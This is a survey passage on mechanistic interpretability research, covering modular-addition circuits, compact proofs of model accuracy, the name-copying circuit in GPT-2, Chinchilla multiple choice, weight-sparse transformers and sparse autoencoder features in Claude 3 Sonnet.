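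There was also a gap in the middle of both accounts. Researchers knew what went into the MLP block and what came out, but they had checked the step between by running every input. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, worked out how the neurons do it in networks with fixed attention. The neurons estimate an area under a curve by adding up rectangles, as students do when they first learn calculus. The area is

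∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

where φ runs once round the circle and ReLU turns negative values into zero. Each neuron has its own value of φ and supplies one rectangle. In the network they studied most closely, the sum of the rectangles was within 3% to 5% of the true area. They trained 151 networks in all, and in 100 of them every neuron had the same main frequency going in and coming out, as this account requires.

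Yip and colleagues also found that the Clock formula fitted the logits of their supposed Pizza network better than the Pizza formula did, explaining 98% of the variance compared with 86%. Most neurons carry a weaker second frequency, twice the first, which raises the correct answer's score specifically when the two numbers are nearly opposite.

By 2025, the distinction between the two algorithms had started to look doubtful. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) examined a Clock network and a Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published, and found the same disc of averaged points in the first-layer neurons of both. They concluded that the Clock, as Zhong and colleagues described it, "does not occur naturally in practice." In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken,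 Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) propose a single description for all these networks, in which each frequency narrows the answer down to a group of candidates and only the right answer is in every group. This resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, by which a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

If the later work is right, the 2023 explanation was correct about the circles, the few frequencies and the peak at the right answer, but wrong about how the network gets from the circles to the peak. That explanation had passed its ablation tests, and researchers would have missed the error even though the network has only 12,769 possible inputs.

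### Proof as a test of explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, set a stricter test by using the explanation to prove that the model has at least a certain accuracy. They studied a transformer with one attention head and no MLP block on an even simpler task, picking the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. In their explanation, the head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number just below it, and copies whatever it attends to.

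Anyone can prove the network's exact accuracy, without explaining how it works, by running it on all 64⁴ inputs (nearly 17 million). But that proof is very long, where length means roughly the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out. At the other extreme, proving that accuracy is at least 0% takes no work. Someone who understands the network should be able to give a short proof that its accuracy is high.

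Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies and ran them on 151 trained networks. One strategy uses the fact that a network like this will get an input with four different numbers right if it gets certain inputs with at most three different numbers right, so only those need checking. To make proofs shorter, the researchers replace parts of the network with simplified versions based on the explanation and assume the worst about whatever the simplification leaves out. They call this "pessimal ablation". Ordinary ablation might replace an unexplained part with its average, but pessimal ablation gives it whatever values would do the most damage.

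| Proof | Operations, roughly | Accuracy proved, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also simplify parts of the network | 2 million | 70.2% |

The second proof is about four million times shorter than the first, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Strategies that relied on still simpler descriptions of the network often guaranteed much less with proofs of about the same length, and one of them guaranteed only 28%.

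The networks were just as accurate as before, so the loss comes from the proofs. A network's attention scores come from multiplying several matrices. Each matrix is a simple one that the explanation describes, plus small leftovers with no pattern that anyone could find. In the real network, the leftovers mostly cancel. Suppose 100 leftovers each add or subtract 0.01. If the signs are random, the total will usually be around 0.1, but a proof that doesn't account for the signs has to allow for a total of 1. Multiplying matrices makes this worse. When Gross and colleagues simplified three of the matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed practically nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel.

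A weak bound therefore doesn't show that an explanation is wrong. Yip and colleagues could prove only that their rectangles were within 48% to 70% of the true area, when the real error was at most 5%. A strong bound is much more informative, and *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) presents compact proofs as a way to judge any mechanistic explanation. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues used such proofs to compare explanations of networks that combine two reorderings of five objects. Two earlier teams had given conflicting explanations of these networks, and neither explanation led to a useful bound. Wu and colleagues merged the two and added structure both had missed. Their proof ran three times faster than trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained.

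### Carrying it to language models

Parts of the algorithm appear in much larger models. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies how three language models with six to eight billion parameters add numbers below 100. All three represent a number as a helix, which combines a straight line for the number's size with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle that repeats every 10 tracks the last digit. The paper argues that the models add by rotating the helices, much like the Clock.

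They tested this on GPT-J, the simplest of the three, by giving it a sum with the wrong first number and then patching in activations for the right one. The real activations raised the right answer's logit by 8.3 points, and activations rebuilt from the helix alone raised it by 7.2. That is good evidence for the helix in addition, but it did worse than a generic summary of the same size when the task was to multiply by 1.5. The patching also left out the sums that GPT-J gets wrong, which are about a fifth of the total. Nikankin and colleagues (2024) think that language models do arithmetic with a collection of rules of thumb rather than a single algorithm.

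*Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) finds that 28 of the about 459,000 neurons in Llama-3.1-8B, all in one layer, compute the sum of two numbers using similar waves. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) reports such waves in the number representations of many pretrained language models, but in models trained only on addition, whether the waves appear can depend on how the text is split into tokens.

Proofs have been harder to scale. For small networks, someone has to write a new proof by hand for each model and task. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to generate a proof from a crosscoder, a second network that rewrites the activations of many layers as one shared set of features. The method gave a meaningful bound for a single MLP layer of a 33-million-parameter model that writes simple stories, but the bound for the whole model was vacuous, meaning it guaranteed nothing.

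Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove something narrower. Researchers often explain a layer of a language model through a more readable stand-in, and the paper proves limits on how far the stand-in can differ from the real layer when words in a sentence are swapped for synonyms. The proofs cover one layer at a time because the software can't yet handle a whole model. In GPT-2, the match got worse in later layers. Retraining one stand-in lowered the proven limit by about 90%, but only two or three of the 20 features most active on a sentence were guaranteed to stay in the top 20. Some of that instability probably comes from GPT-2 itself, which changes its next word in 21% of cases when a single word is replaced with a synonym.

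Another approach estimates a network's average output instead of addressing the worst case. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) presents a method for doing this from the weights, without running the network on any inputs. So far, the method is more efficient than sampling only for wide, untrained networks with random weights.

Nanda and colleagues warned that their analysis took a lot of manual work and that larger models use more circuits to do harder things. This case also had three advantages that more labour wouldn't supply. They knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute, so they could recognise a method for computing it. They could run all 12,769 questions, whereas a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ ten-token prompts. And the network turned out to have a short, true description, consisting of a few frequencies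 and a page of trigonometry. Some researchers want to start with tiny language models and work upwards, but nobody knows whether even a tiny model's handling of English can be described so briefly.

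## One behaviour explained at three scales: GPT-2, Chinchilla and sparse models

Researchers usually pick one narrow behaviour of a language model and look for its circuit, the set of connected parts that together produce that behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the circuit that completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". It has since become the most studied circuit in any language model.

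### Finding the second name in GPT-2 small

GPT-2 small has 117 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Wang and colleagues generated sentences like the one about Mary and John from 15 templates, filling in random names, places and objects. In 99.3% of them, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

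They chose this task because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, discard the one that appears twice and output the one that is left. To see which heads carry out that procedure, they compared each sentence with a version that had the same grammar but three different names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi gave a drink to". They took a head's activation from the three-name version and inserted it into the original sentence along only one route, such as straight to the logits or to one later head. If the gap between the logits for Mary and John shrank, that route mattered. They worked backwards through the model, starting from the logits.

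In the order in which the model uses them, the main groups of heads are:

- Duplicate-token heads, which operate at the second "John". They attend to the first "John" and signal that the name has appeared before.
- Previous-token heads and induction heads, which produce the same signal by a longer route. A previous-token head marks "went" as the word that came after "John", and an induction head at the second "John" finds that mark.
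- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject), which operate at the final "to". They pick up the signal from the second "John" and make later heads attend less to John, mostly by passing on where the first "John" is and partly by passing on the name itself.
- Three name-mover heads, which also operate at "to". With John suppressed, they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues tested the copying separately by feeding names straight into the name movers. The same name was among the top five predictions over 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads lower the score of whichever name they attend to. The researchers guess that these heads keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

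The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, including eight backup heads described below. Wang and colleagues also give its size as 1.1%, counting each head separately at every position in the sentence. When they replaced the activations of everything they were testing outside the circuit with averages from the three-name sentences, the gap between the names fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit recovered 87% of the effect.

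When Wang and colleagues tested the circuit, they removed only attention heads and left the MLP blocks running. In separate tests, removing any single MLP block except the first did little harm, but removing all of them after the first made the model unable to do the task. The circuit therefore describes how attention heads pass names around, but it relies on MLP blocks that nobody had analysed. Wang and colleagues also couldn't explain how the S-inhibition heads come to attend to the right place.

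The explanation did predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the part in which John gives something away. The model gave John a higher probability than Mary 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence was about John, this happened only 0.4% of the time, so the extra length didn't cause the errors. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing the circuit. They also found that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the templates and which their account doesn't cover.

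### Other parts compensate

To check that they hadn't missed any name movers, Wang and colleagues ablated all three at once. The gap between the names fell by only 5%, although they had expected the behaviour to collapse. Other heads, which normally did something else or contributed little, had started copying the name. The researchers called the eight strongest "backup name movers". They suspect the cause is dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network, so that the network learns to work without them.

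Compensation is a problem for anyone who uses ablation to decide what matters, because an ablation with no effect can mean two quite different things. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, separate them with a toy model in which a later part adds something to the output of an earlier one. Suppose the earlier part normally outputs 3, and a researcher sets it to 0:

| Case | Earlier part | Later part adds | Output | Output after ablation |
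|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure | 3 | −3 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-repair | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Ablating the earlier part leaves the output unchanged in both cases. In the erasure case, the earlier part never affected the output, because the later part always cancelled it. In the self-repair case, the earlier part normally supplies the whole output, and the later part replaces it only when it is missing. McGrath and colleagues report that both simple cases resemble behaviour in real language models. Researchers were still studying such corrections in 2026, in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*.

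Wang and colleagues responded with a stricter test they call completeness. They removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model, and checked whether both got worse by the same amount. If the full model's performance drops less, it must contain something the circuit lacks. The 26-head circuit passed when they removed heads at random or one group at a time. But when they searched for the most damaging combinations, they found some that made the circuit and the model differ by 3.09, nearly as much as the original gap of 3.56. They couldn't explain what those combinations had in common.

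The completeness test also showed that the 87% figure is weak evidence that a circuit is complete. A smaller circuit, without the backup heads or the two heads that lower scores, came within 0.1 of the full model's score of 3.56, while the 26-head circuit was 0.46 away. But the smaller circuit failed the easier completeness tests, because it left out heads that the model uses or can fall back on.

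### One circuit, many scores

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the same circuit and found that its faithfulness score depends heavily on how it is measured. Researchers have to decide whether to ablate whole heads or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every word or only at the words where the head isn't part of the circuit. They also have to choose whether to replace the original activation with zero, an average or an activation from another sentence. The paper compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

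With other reasonable choices, the 87% rose above 100% or fell below zero. A score above 100% means that the circuit alone predicts Mary over John by a wider margin than the full model does, and a negative score means that it predicts John over Mary. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as a set of connections at particular words, so ablating connections at those words is arguably the fairest test. That test gave a median score well over 100%.

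The circuit's percentage score also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model scores the right name above the wrong one by 4 on one sentence and by 0.1 on another, while the circuit's margins are 3 and 0.3. Averaging the margins first gives 1.65 for the circuit and 2.05 for the model, or 80%. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75% and 300%, which average to 188%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Scores for single sentences varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent, so the circuit matches the model on average but often not on a particular sentence.

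Miller and colleagues used a tiny transformer to show why there may be no correct score. Its weights come from a compiler instead of from training, so its algorithm is known. At each position in a text, it computes the share of characters so far that are x's. One connection gives an attention head the position of each character. If a researcher ablates that connection by setting it to zero, the network fails, so the connection belongs in the circuit. If the researcher instead replaces its value with one from another text, nothing changes, because the positions are the same in every text. Three automated methods for finding circuits had seemed to do badly on such networks because they used replacements from other texts, while the circuits they were scored against had been defined using zeros. When Miller and colleagues made the two match, all three methods recovered the circuit perfectly.

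They conclude that the right kind of ablation depends on the question. To find out why GPT-2 outputs a name at all, a researcher should use zeros. To find out only how it picks between Mary and John, the researcher should use averages, which preserve the information that a name comes next. This is sensible, but it means that a faithfulness score is hard to interpret without a description of the ablation used. The evidence for what individual heads do in the GPT-2 circuit is more robust than the 87% score, because much of it comes from separate tests, such as the one for copying.

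### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Wang and colleagues briefly examined GPT-2 medium, the next size up, and found that some of the heads that most affect the answer don't attend to either name. In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried circuit analysis on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many as GPT-2 small.

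Lieberum and colleagues studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark covering subjects from high-school biology to accounting. Smaller models can't do this. A 7-billion-parameter version of Chinchilla picked the right letter 26% of the time, about as often as guessing, although it did slightly better (32%) when the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the answers' text. The 70-billion-parameter model picked the right letter 68% of the time. Only the largest model could pick the letter next to a given word, which takes no knowledge of any subject. The researchers therefore asked how Chinchilla gets from the right answer to its letter, not how it works out which answer is right.

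Three existing methods carried over to Chinchilla without much trouble. The first measures each component's direct effect on each answer letter. Every component adds its output to the residual stream, so this effect can be calculated by multiplying the output by the matrix that produces the logits, without running the model again. Of Chinchilla's 5,200 components (5,120 heads and 80 MLP blocks), 45 accounted for 80% of the total positive direct effect. The second method looks at where the heads attend. The third, activation patching, copies activations from one question into another. When the researchers copied all 45 components' activations from a question whose answer was C into a question with a different answer, the model mostly answered C.

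Of the 45 components, 32 are heads. "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the right answer and raise its score. A second type mostly attends to one particular letter, whether or not it is right, and a third spreads its attention evenly over all four. A fourth type, late in the model, seems to amplify information already there. Earlier in the model, Lieberum and colleagues found heads that carry information from the text of the right answer to the end of the prompt, where the correct letter heads use it. They didn't verify every step of this process.

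Lieberum and colleagues first ran into difficulty when they tried to identify what information the correct letter heads use. An attention head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each earlier token, and attends most where the two match. They found they could compress the queries and keys of these heads into three dimensions without hurting performance on the benchmark. They guessed that the three dimensions represent a position in a list, so that a query for "third item" would match the key on the letter C.

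The correct letter heads seem to respond partly to an item's place in a list and partly to the familiar letters. Changing the punctuation or removing the introduction to the question made little difference. But when the researchers replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the performance they were meant to explain. With the numbers 1 to 4, Chinchilla did badly at the task, and the heads seemed to contribute nothing. The keys for the new labels pointed in roughly the same directions as before, but were smaller.

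Lieberum and colleagues wrote the heads' algorithm as six lines of code, with names such as "correct item number", but they warn that these names are only roughly right. Nobody could predict from the code what the heads do with options labelled 1, 2, C and D. They also call their results "relatively noisy and at times contradictory". For example, the two components with the largest direct effects had much smaller effects when patched. Later parts of the model may have reduced these components' contribution or compensated for the patching, but nobody knows which.

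In this case, growth made the model's components harder to understand than to find. Finding 45 components among 5,200 was fairly easy, given a suitable task. Describing what they compute took a lot of manual work, and the description held only for questions labelled in the usual way.

### Making the model simpler

Heads and neurons in ordinary models are hard to describe because many of them have several functions. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them as overlapping directions. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this overlap while training small transformers at OpenAI to predict Python code.

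In an ordinary transformer, nearly every weight is nonzero, so each neuron takes input from the whole residual stream. After every training step, Gao and colleagues kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the others to zero. They kept all the weights at first and gradually lowered the number, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero by the end. With so few connections, a model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

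They then wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model has to close a string of text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. To find a task's circuit, they gave every node an on-off switch. A node is a single neuron or one channel (a single number) in an attention head or the residual stream. They then used an optimiser to search for the fewest nodes that could still do the task, holding switched-off nodes at their average activation over the training data. At the same accuracy, circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well.

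The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string. The researchers could follow individual weights in this circuit, whereas the smallest parts of the GPT-2 circuit are whole attention heads.

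Another circuit determines whether a list in Python needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the result over all the preceding text, so a higher average means deeper nesting. But the average also falls as the list gets longer. If two of the first 20 tokens are opening brackets, the average is 0.1, but if the list continues to 80 tokens without another bracket, it falls to 0.025. Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would therefore close long nested lists with one bracket instead of two, and it did. They also made it add an extra bracket by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Dense models of similar ability had the same weakness. This is stronger evidence for the explanation than a high ablation score, because the researchers used it to correctly predict mistakes by the full model on inputs outside the original task.

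Gao and colleagues explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. The components of these circuits also do other things in the model. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Six channels in the bracket circuit have 283 connections to the rest of the model. When the researchers checked the quotation-mark nodes across all kinds of code, only some still had a single meaning.

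### The price, and bridges to ordinary models

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that scattered nonzero weights don't form the solid blocks of numbers that hardware processes fastest. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second on such blocks, but only about 60 trillion on anything else. Gao and colleagues think better software would help, but that models like theirs will probably never match the best dense ones.

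Making a model sparser made its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Increasing the total number of weights, while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same, made the circuits smaller and the predictions better. But the researchers couldn't keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed this as a challenge in November 2026.

Because sparse models take so much compute, Gao and colleagues also tried using one to explain an existing dense model. They trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" before every attention and MLP block. Each bridge converts the dense model's activations into sparse ones and back. The training aims for a calculation that starts in one model, crosses a bridge and finishes in the other to give the same prediction as the dense model.

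To test this, Gao and colleagues gave both models a string that opened with a double quotation mark. In the sparse model, they changed the channel for the type of mark as if the mark had been single, then passed the change across the bridge to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar edit, meant to make it end a line with a colon, had a weaker effect. These two examples suggest that the models share some representations, but they don't yet show that the sparse circuit correctly describes the dense model. Gao and colleagues suggest training bridged models on narrow but important kinds of text, such as deception, instead of covering everything a large model does.

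### Are the sparse circuits faithful?

Gao and colleagues acknowledge that ablating a node by freezing it at its average may push the model into an unusual state, but they argue that this should usually make a circuit look worse than it is. They also found that removing the circuit while leaving everything else in place ruined performance. Copying activations between paired prompts gave better scores in early experiments, but it missed parts of the circuit. For example, if both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, the method misses the part that copies the name.

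They concede that their circuits fail a stricter test called causal scrubbing. In this test, the result must stay the same when parts outside the circuit take any value they have on ordinary text, not only their average, and when activations with the same supposed meaning are swapped.

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori (2026) reproduced the main results and presented evidence that the pruned circuits don't reflect what the models compute. This can happen because the pruning method optimises for a small set of nodes that gets the right answer, whether or not it does so in the same way as the full model. The successful predictions about brackets partly answer this objection, because they held in unpruned models, but they cover only one circuit.

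In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning the model or choosing a specific task. They deleted one weight at a time and recorded where in a large sample of text the predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid no more than 25%. They repeated this test on ten new samples of text.

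| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Sparse, trained on Python code | 15% |
| Sparse, trained on simple stories | 9.6% |
| Dense, trained on simple stories | 1.5% |
| Dense, trained on general text | 0.4% |

The first model in the table comes from Gao and colleagues, and Drori trained the two story models. The comparison supports sparse training, since readable weights are several times as common in the sparse models. These models are still far from fully understood, because about 85% of the nonzero weights in the best one have no reliable rule. Even a reliable rule describes only when a weight matters, not what it contributes.

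### Sparse neurons and sparse factors

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, limited activations instead of weights. Their five-layer model writes children's stories, and only 8 of the 8,192 neurons in each layer can be active at once. Given "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", it predicts "eat" with a probability of 0.98. Eleven neurons, including one that responds to hunger, are enough to keep 95% of that probability. Removing those eleven leaves 20% of it, so other neurons contribute too. In 14 of 15 further examples, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12. Each circuit explains a single prediction, so it covers even less than the GPT-2 circuit, which was meant to hold for all 15 templates. Korznikov and colleagues mainly want to use the model to test other interpretability methods, because they know what its units are.

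Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, start from an ordinary model that someone has already trained. They approximate a matrix of weights W as the product of two sparse matrices:

W ≈ A × B

Each column of A, with the matching row of B, forms a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. Researchers can ablate these units as they would heads or neurons. Yan and colleagues tried this on several models, the largest being Qwen3.5-27B. Their circuits needed fewer connections than those from two rival methods to have the same effect on a task. They repeated the GPT-2 tests, ablating with zeros instead of averages, and got the same ranking, which addresses Miller and colleagues' concern about that choice.

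Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix in the 27-billion-parameter model, however. In GPT-2 small, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices, and the errors added up until the researchers adjusted the remaining weights. The adjusted model predicted text about as well as a sparse model they had trained from scratch on 140 times as much text. Both models kept about a third of their weights, though, compared with one in 1,000 in the sparsest models from Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also warn that their units interact and may not each have a single meaning.

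Other researchers do not change the weights of large models, but look for better units in their activations. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues build circuits from ordinary neurons, while Anthropic's attribution graphs use features learned by a second network.

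## Learned features and traced computations in Claude models

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, began using a second network because individual neurons are often hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (the messages a browser sends to a website) and Korean text. A well-known neuron in an image classifier responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. They can't tell from the first neuron's activation whether the model is processing a citation or Korean text, so a circuit diagram full of such neurons would explain very little.

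### Three features in two dimensions

The usual explanation has been superposition, in which features share neurons. Most of what a language model might need to represent is rare. Little of its training text is in Korean, and even less mentions any particular bridge, so a neuron reserved for one such feature would be idle nearly all the time. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) explored whether a network could do better by sharing neurons among features than by reserving one for each.

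Suppose a network has only two numbers in which to store three features, A, B and C. It could give A and B a number each and ignore C. Or it could give each feature a direction, with the three directions 120° apart, like lines from the centre of an equilateral triangle to its corners:

A = (1, 0), B = (−0.5, 0.87), C = (−0.5, −0.87)

The network stores the features that are present by adding up their directions. It reads a feature back by multiplying the stored pair by that feature's direction, number by number, and adding the results. ReLU then turns negative readings into zero.

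| Features present | Stored pair | Readings for A, B, C | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

The readings of −0.5 in the first row are interference, because A's presence changes the readings for B and C. ReLU removes this interference, so a feature that appears alone comes back exactly. When two features appear together, each comes back at half strength, and when three appear together, they cancel out.

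Whether this arrangement is worthwhile depends on how often features coincide. If each is present in 1% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more coincide in only about 0.03% of inputs, whereas ignoring C would lose it every time it appeared. If each is present in half of inputs, two or more coincide half the time. Neither of the two stored numbers represents a single feature. The second, for instance, rises with B and falls with C.

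Elhage and colleagues trained tiny networks to compress lists of features and recover them. When features were common, the networks kept the most important ones and dropped the rest. As features became rarer, the networks stored more of them than they had dimensions. Five equally important features, each present 5% of the time, formed a regular pentagon. Networks without ReLU never stored more features than they had dimensions, because they could not remove the interference between features.

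Real networks have thousands of dimensions, and the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with dimension, so they have room for a great many features. But Elhage and colleagues admitted that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". In October 2026, Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image classifier with the cat-and-car neuron.

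One response is to train models whose neurons don't share features. Anthropic tried this by forcing most neurons to be inactive, even allowing only one to be active at a time, but it didn't work. Bricken and colleagues explain why with an example of a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. The model predicts the next word in four equally common contexts, each followed by a different word. If the neuron turns on for only one context, the model predicts that context's word correctly and gives equal probability to three words in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3, or 0.82. If the neuron turns on for two contexts, the model always splits its probability between two words, and its loss is ln 2, or 0.69. Training favours the lower loss, so the neuron ends up with two meanings even without superposition. Anthropic therefore left the model as it was and looked for the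 features afterwards.

### The sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the first one's activations as a few active features out of a very large set. It has two steps. The encoder turns a list of activations x into feature activations f, and the decoder uses those to rebuild x:

fᵢ = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b) + bₑ)ᵢ

x̂ = b + Σ fᵢ dᵢ

Here Wₑ is a matrix of weights, b and bₑ are constants, and dᵢ is the direction of feature i. Training adjusts all of them to minimise

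loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term measures how far the rebuilt activations are from the real ones. The second penalizes feature activations in proportion to their size, and researchers choose λ to set the strength of the penalty.

The triangle shows why the penalty is necessary. When only A is present, the stored pair is (1, 0). An autoencoder that had learned the three directions could rebuild this pair with A at 1 and the others at 0, or equally well with A at 1.5 and B and C at 0.5 each, because equal amounts of the three cancel out. The second answer has a total activation of 2.5 instead of 1, so the penalty rules it out. The penalty also distorts the right answer a little. With λ at 0.2, the lowest loss comes from setting A to 0.9, because the resulting error adds less to the loss than the last 0.1 of activation would.

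Researchers don't choose the autoencoder's features in advance. After training, they find the texts on which a feature is most active, guess what those texts have in common and test the guess.

### From 512 neurons to one layer of Claude 3 Sonnet

Bricken and colleagues started with a one-layer transformer that had 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 features on eight billion samples of its activations, and studied one with 4,096 features most closely.

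One feature responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature is active and 98% of those on which it is strongly active. Removing the feature made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. The feature would probably never have been found by examining only neurons, because just one neuron had an Arabic text among the 20 texts that most strongly activated it, and it had only one. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a very similar feature, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two features' activations.

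Bricken and colleagues picked that feature partly because Arabic script is easy to detect automatically. To assess typical features, one of the researchers scored a mixture of 162 features and neurons without knowing which were which. The score measured how well a single explanation fitted both weak and strong activations, because many polysemantic neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest activations. The researchers considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the scorer couldn't come up with any explanation. The exact medians may not be reliable because one member of the team did all the scoring, but the gap between them is very wide.

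Bricken and colleagues tested whether an autoencoder's meaningful features could come from the text alone, regardless of what the model had learned. They shuffled the transformer's weights, much as Adebayo and colleagues had done to check saliency maps, and trained a new autoencoder on the shuffled model's activations. Many of the new features responded to a single token, and the researchers couldn't make much sense of the others. So the text alone doesn't account for the richer features found in the original model.

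When the autoencoder's output replaced the real activations, the model kept 79% of the improvement in loss that its MLP layer normally provides. The largest autoencoder, with 32 times as many features, kept 94.5%. Its features were also narrower. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for base64, a way of writing files as text. The one with 4,096 features had three, and the next size up had many more. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred features for the word "the" in different contexts. The number of features found in a model therefore depends partly on the size of the autoencoder a researcher chooses.

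Huben, Cunningham and colleagues (2024) developed the method independently at about the same time, and described it in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*. In its summary of *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic was optimistic, describing the next obstacle as "engineering rather than science."

Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial chatbot model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024). They trained three autoencoders, with roughly 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features, on the residual stream at a single point about halfway through the model. On a typical token, fewer than 300 features were active, and they explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder never became active, which left around 12 million in use.

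The most famous of these features responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. It is active on text that mentions the bridge in English, Japanese or Russian, and on photographs of it, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Templeton and colleagues then tried steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction in a model's activations to change its behaviour. They held the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked Claude about its physical form. Claude replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, whereas it normally answers that it is an AI and has no physical form.

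Steering shows that the direction affects what the model writes and that the effect fits the label. But ten times the maximum is far outside normal operation, so the experiment is weak evidence of what the feature contributes to an ordinary answer. Other features were more relevant to safety. One responds to bugs in many kinds of code, and when the researchers strengthened it, Claude reported an error in working code. They also found features for deception, flattery and scam emails, and warned that a model can have a feature for deception without being deceptive, since it needs one to understand a detective story.

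Templeton and colleagues reported that they had missed many of Claude's features. Claude could list all the boroughs of London, but they found features for only about 60% of them. Rare concepts are the main difficulty. The team estimated that finding a concept that appears once in a billion tokens would take about a billion working features. They thought the number of features they had found was probably orders of magnitude too low, and that finding every feature in every layer would take much more computation than training Claude did.

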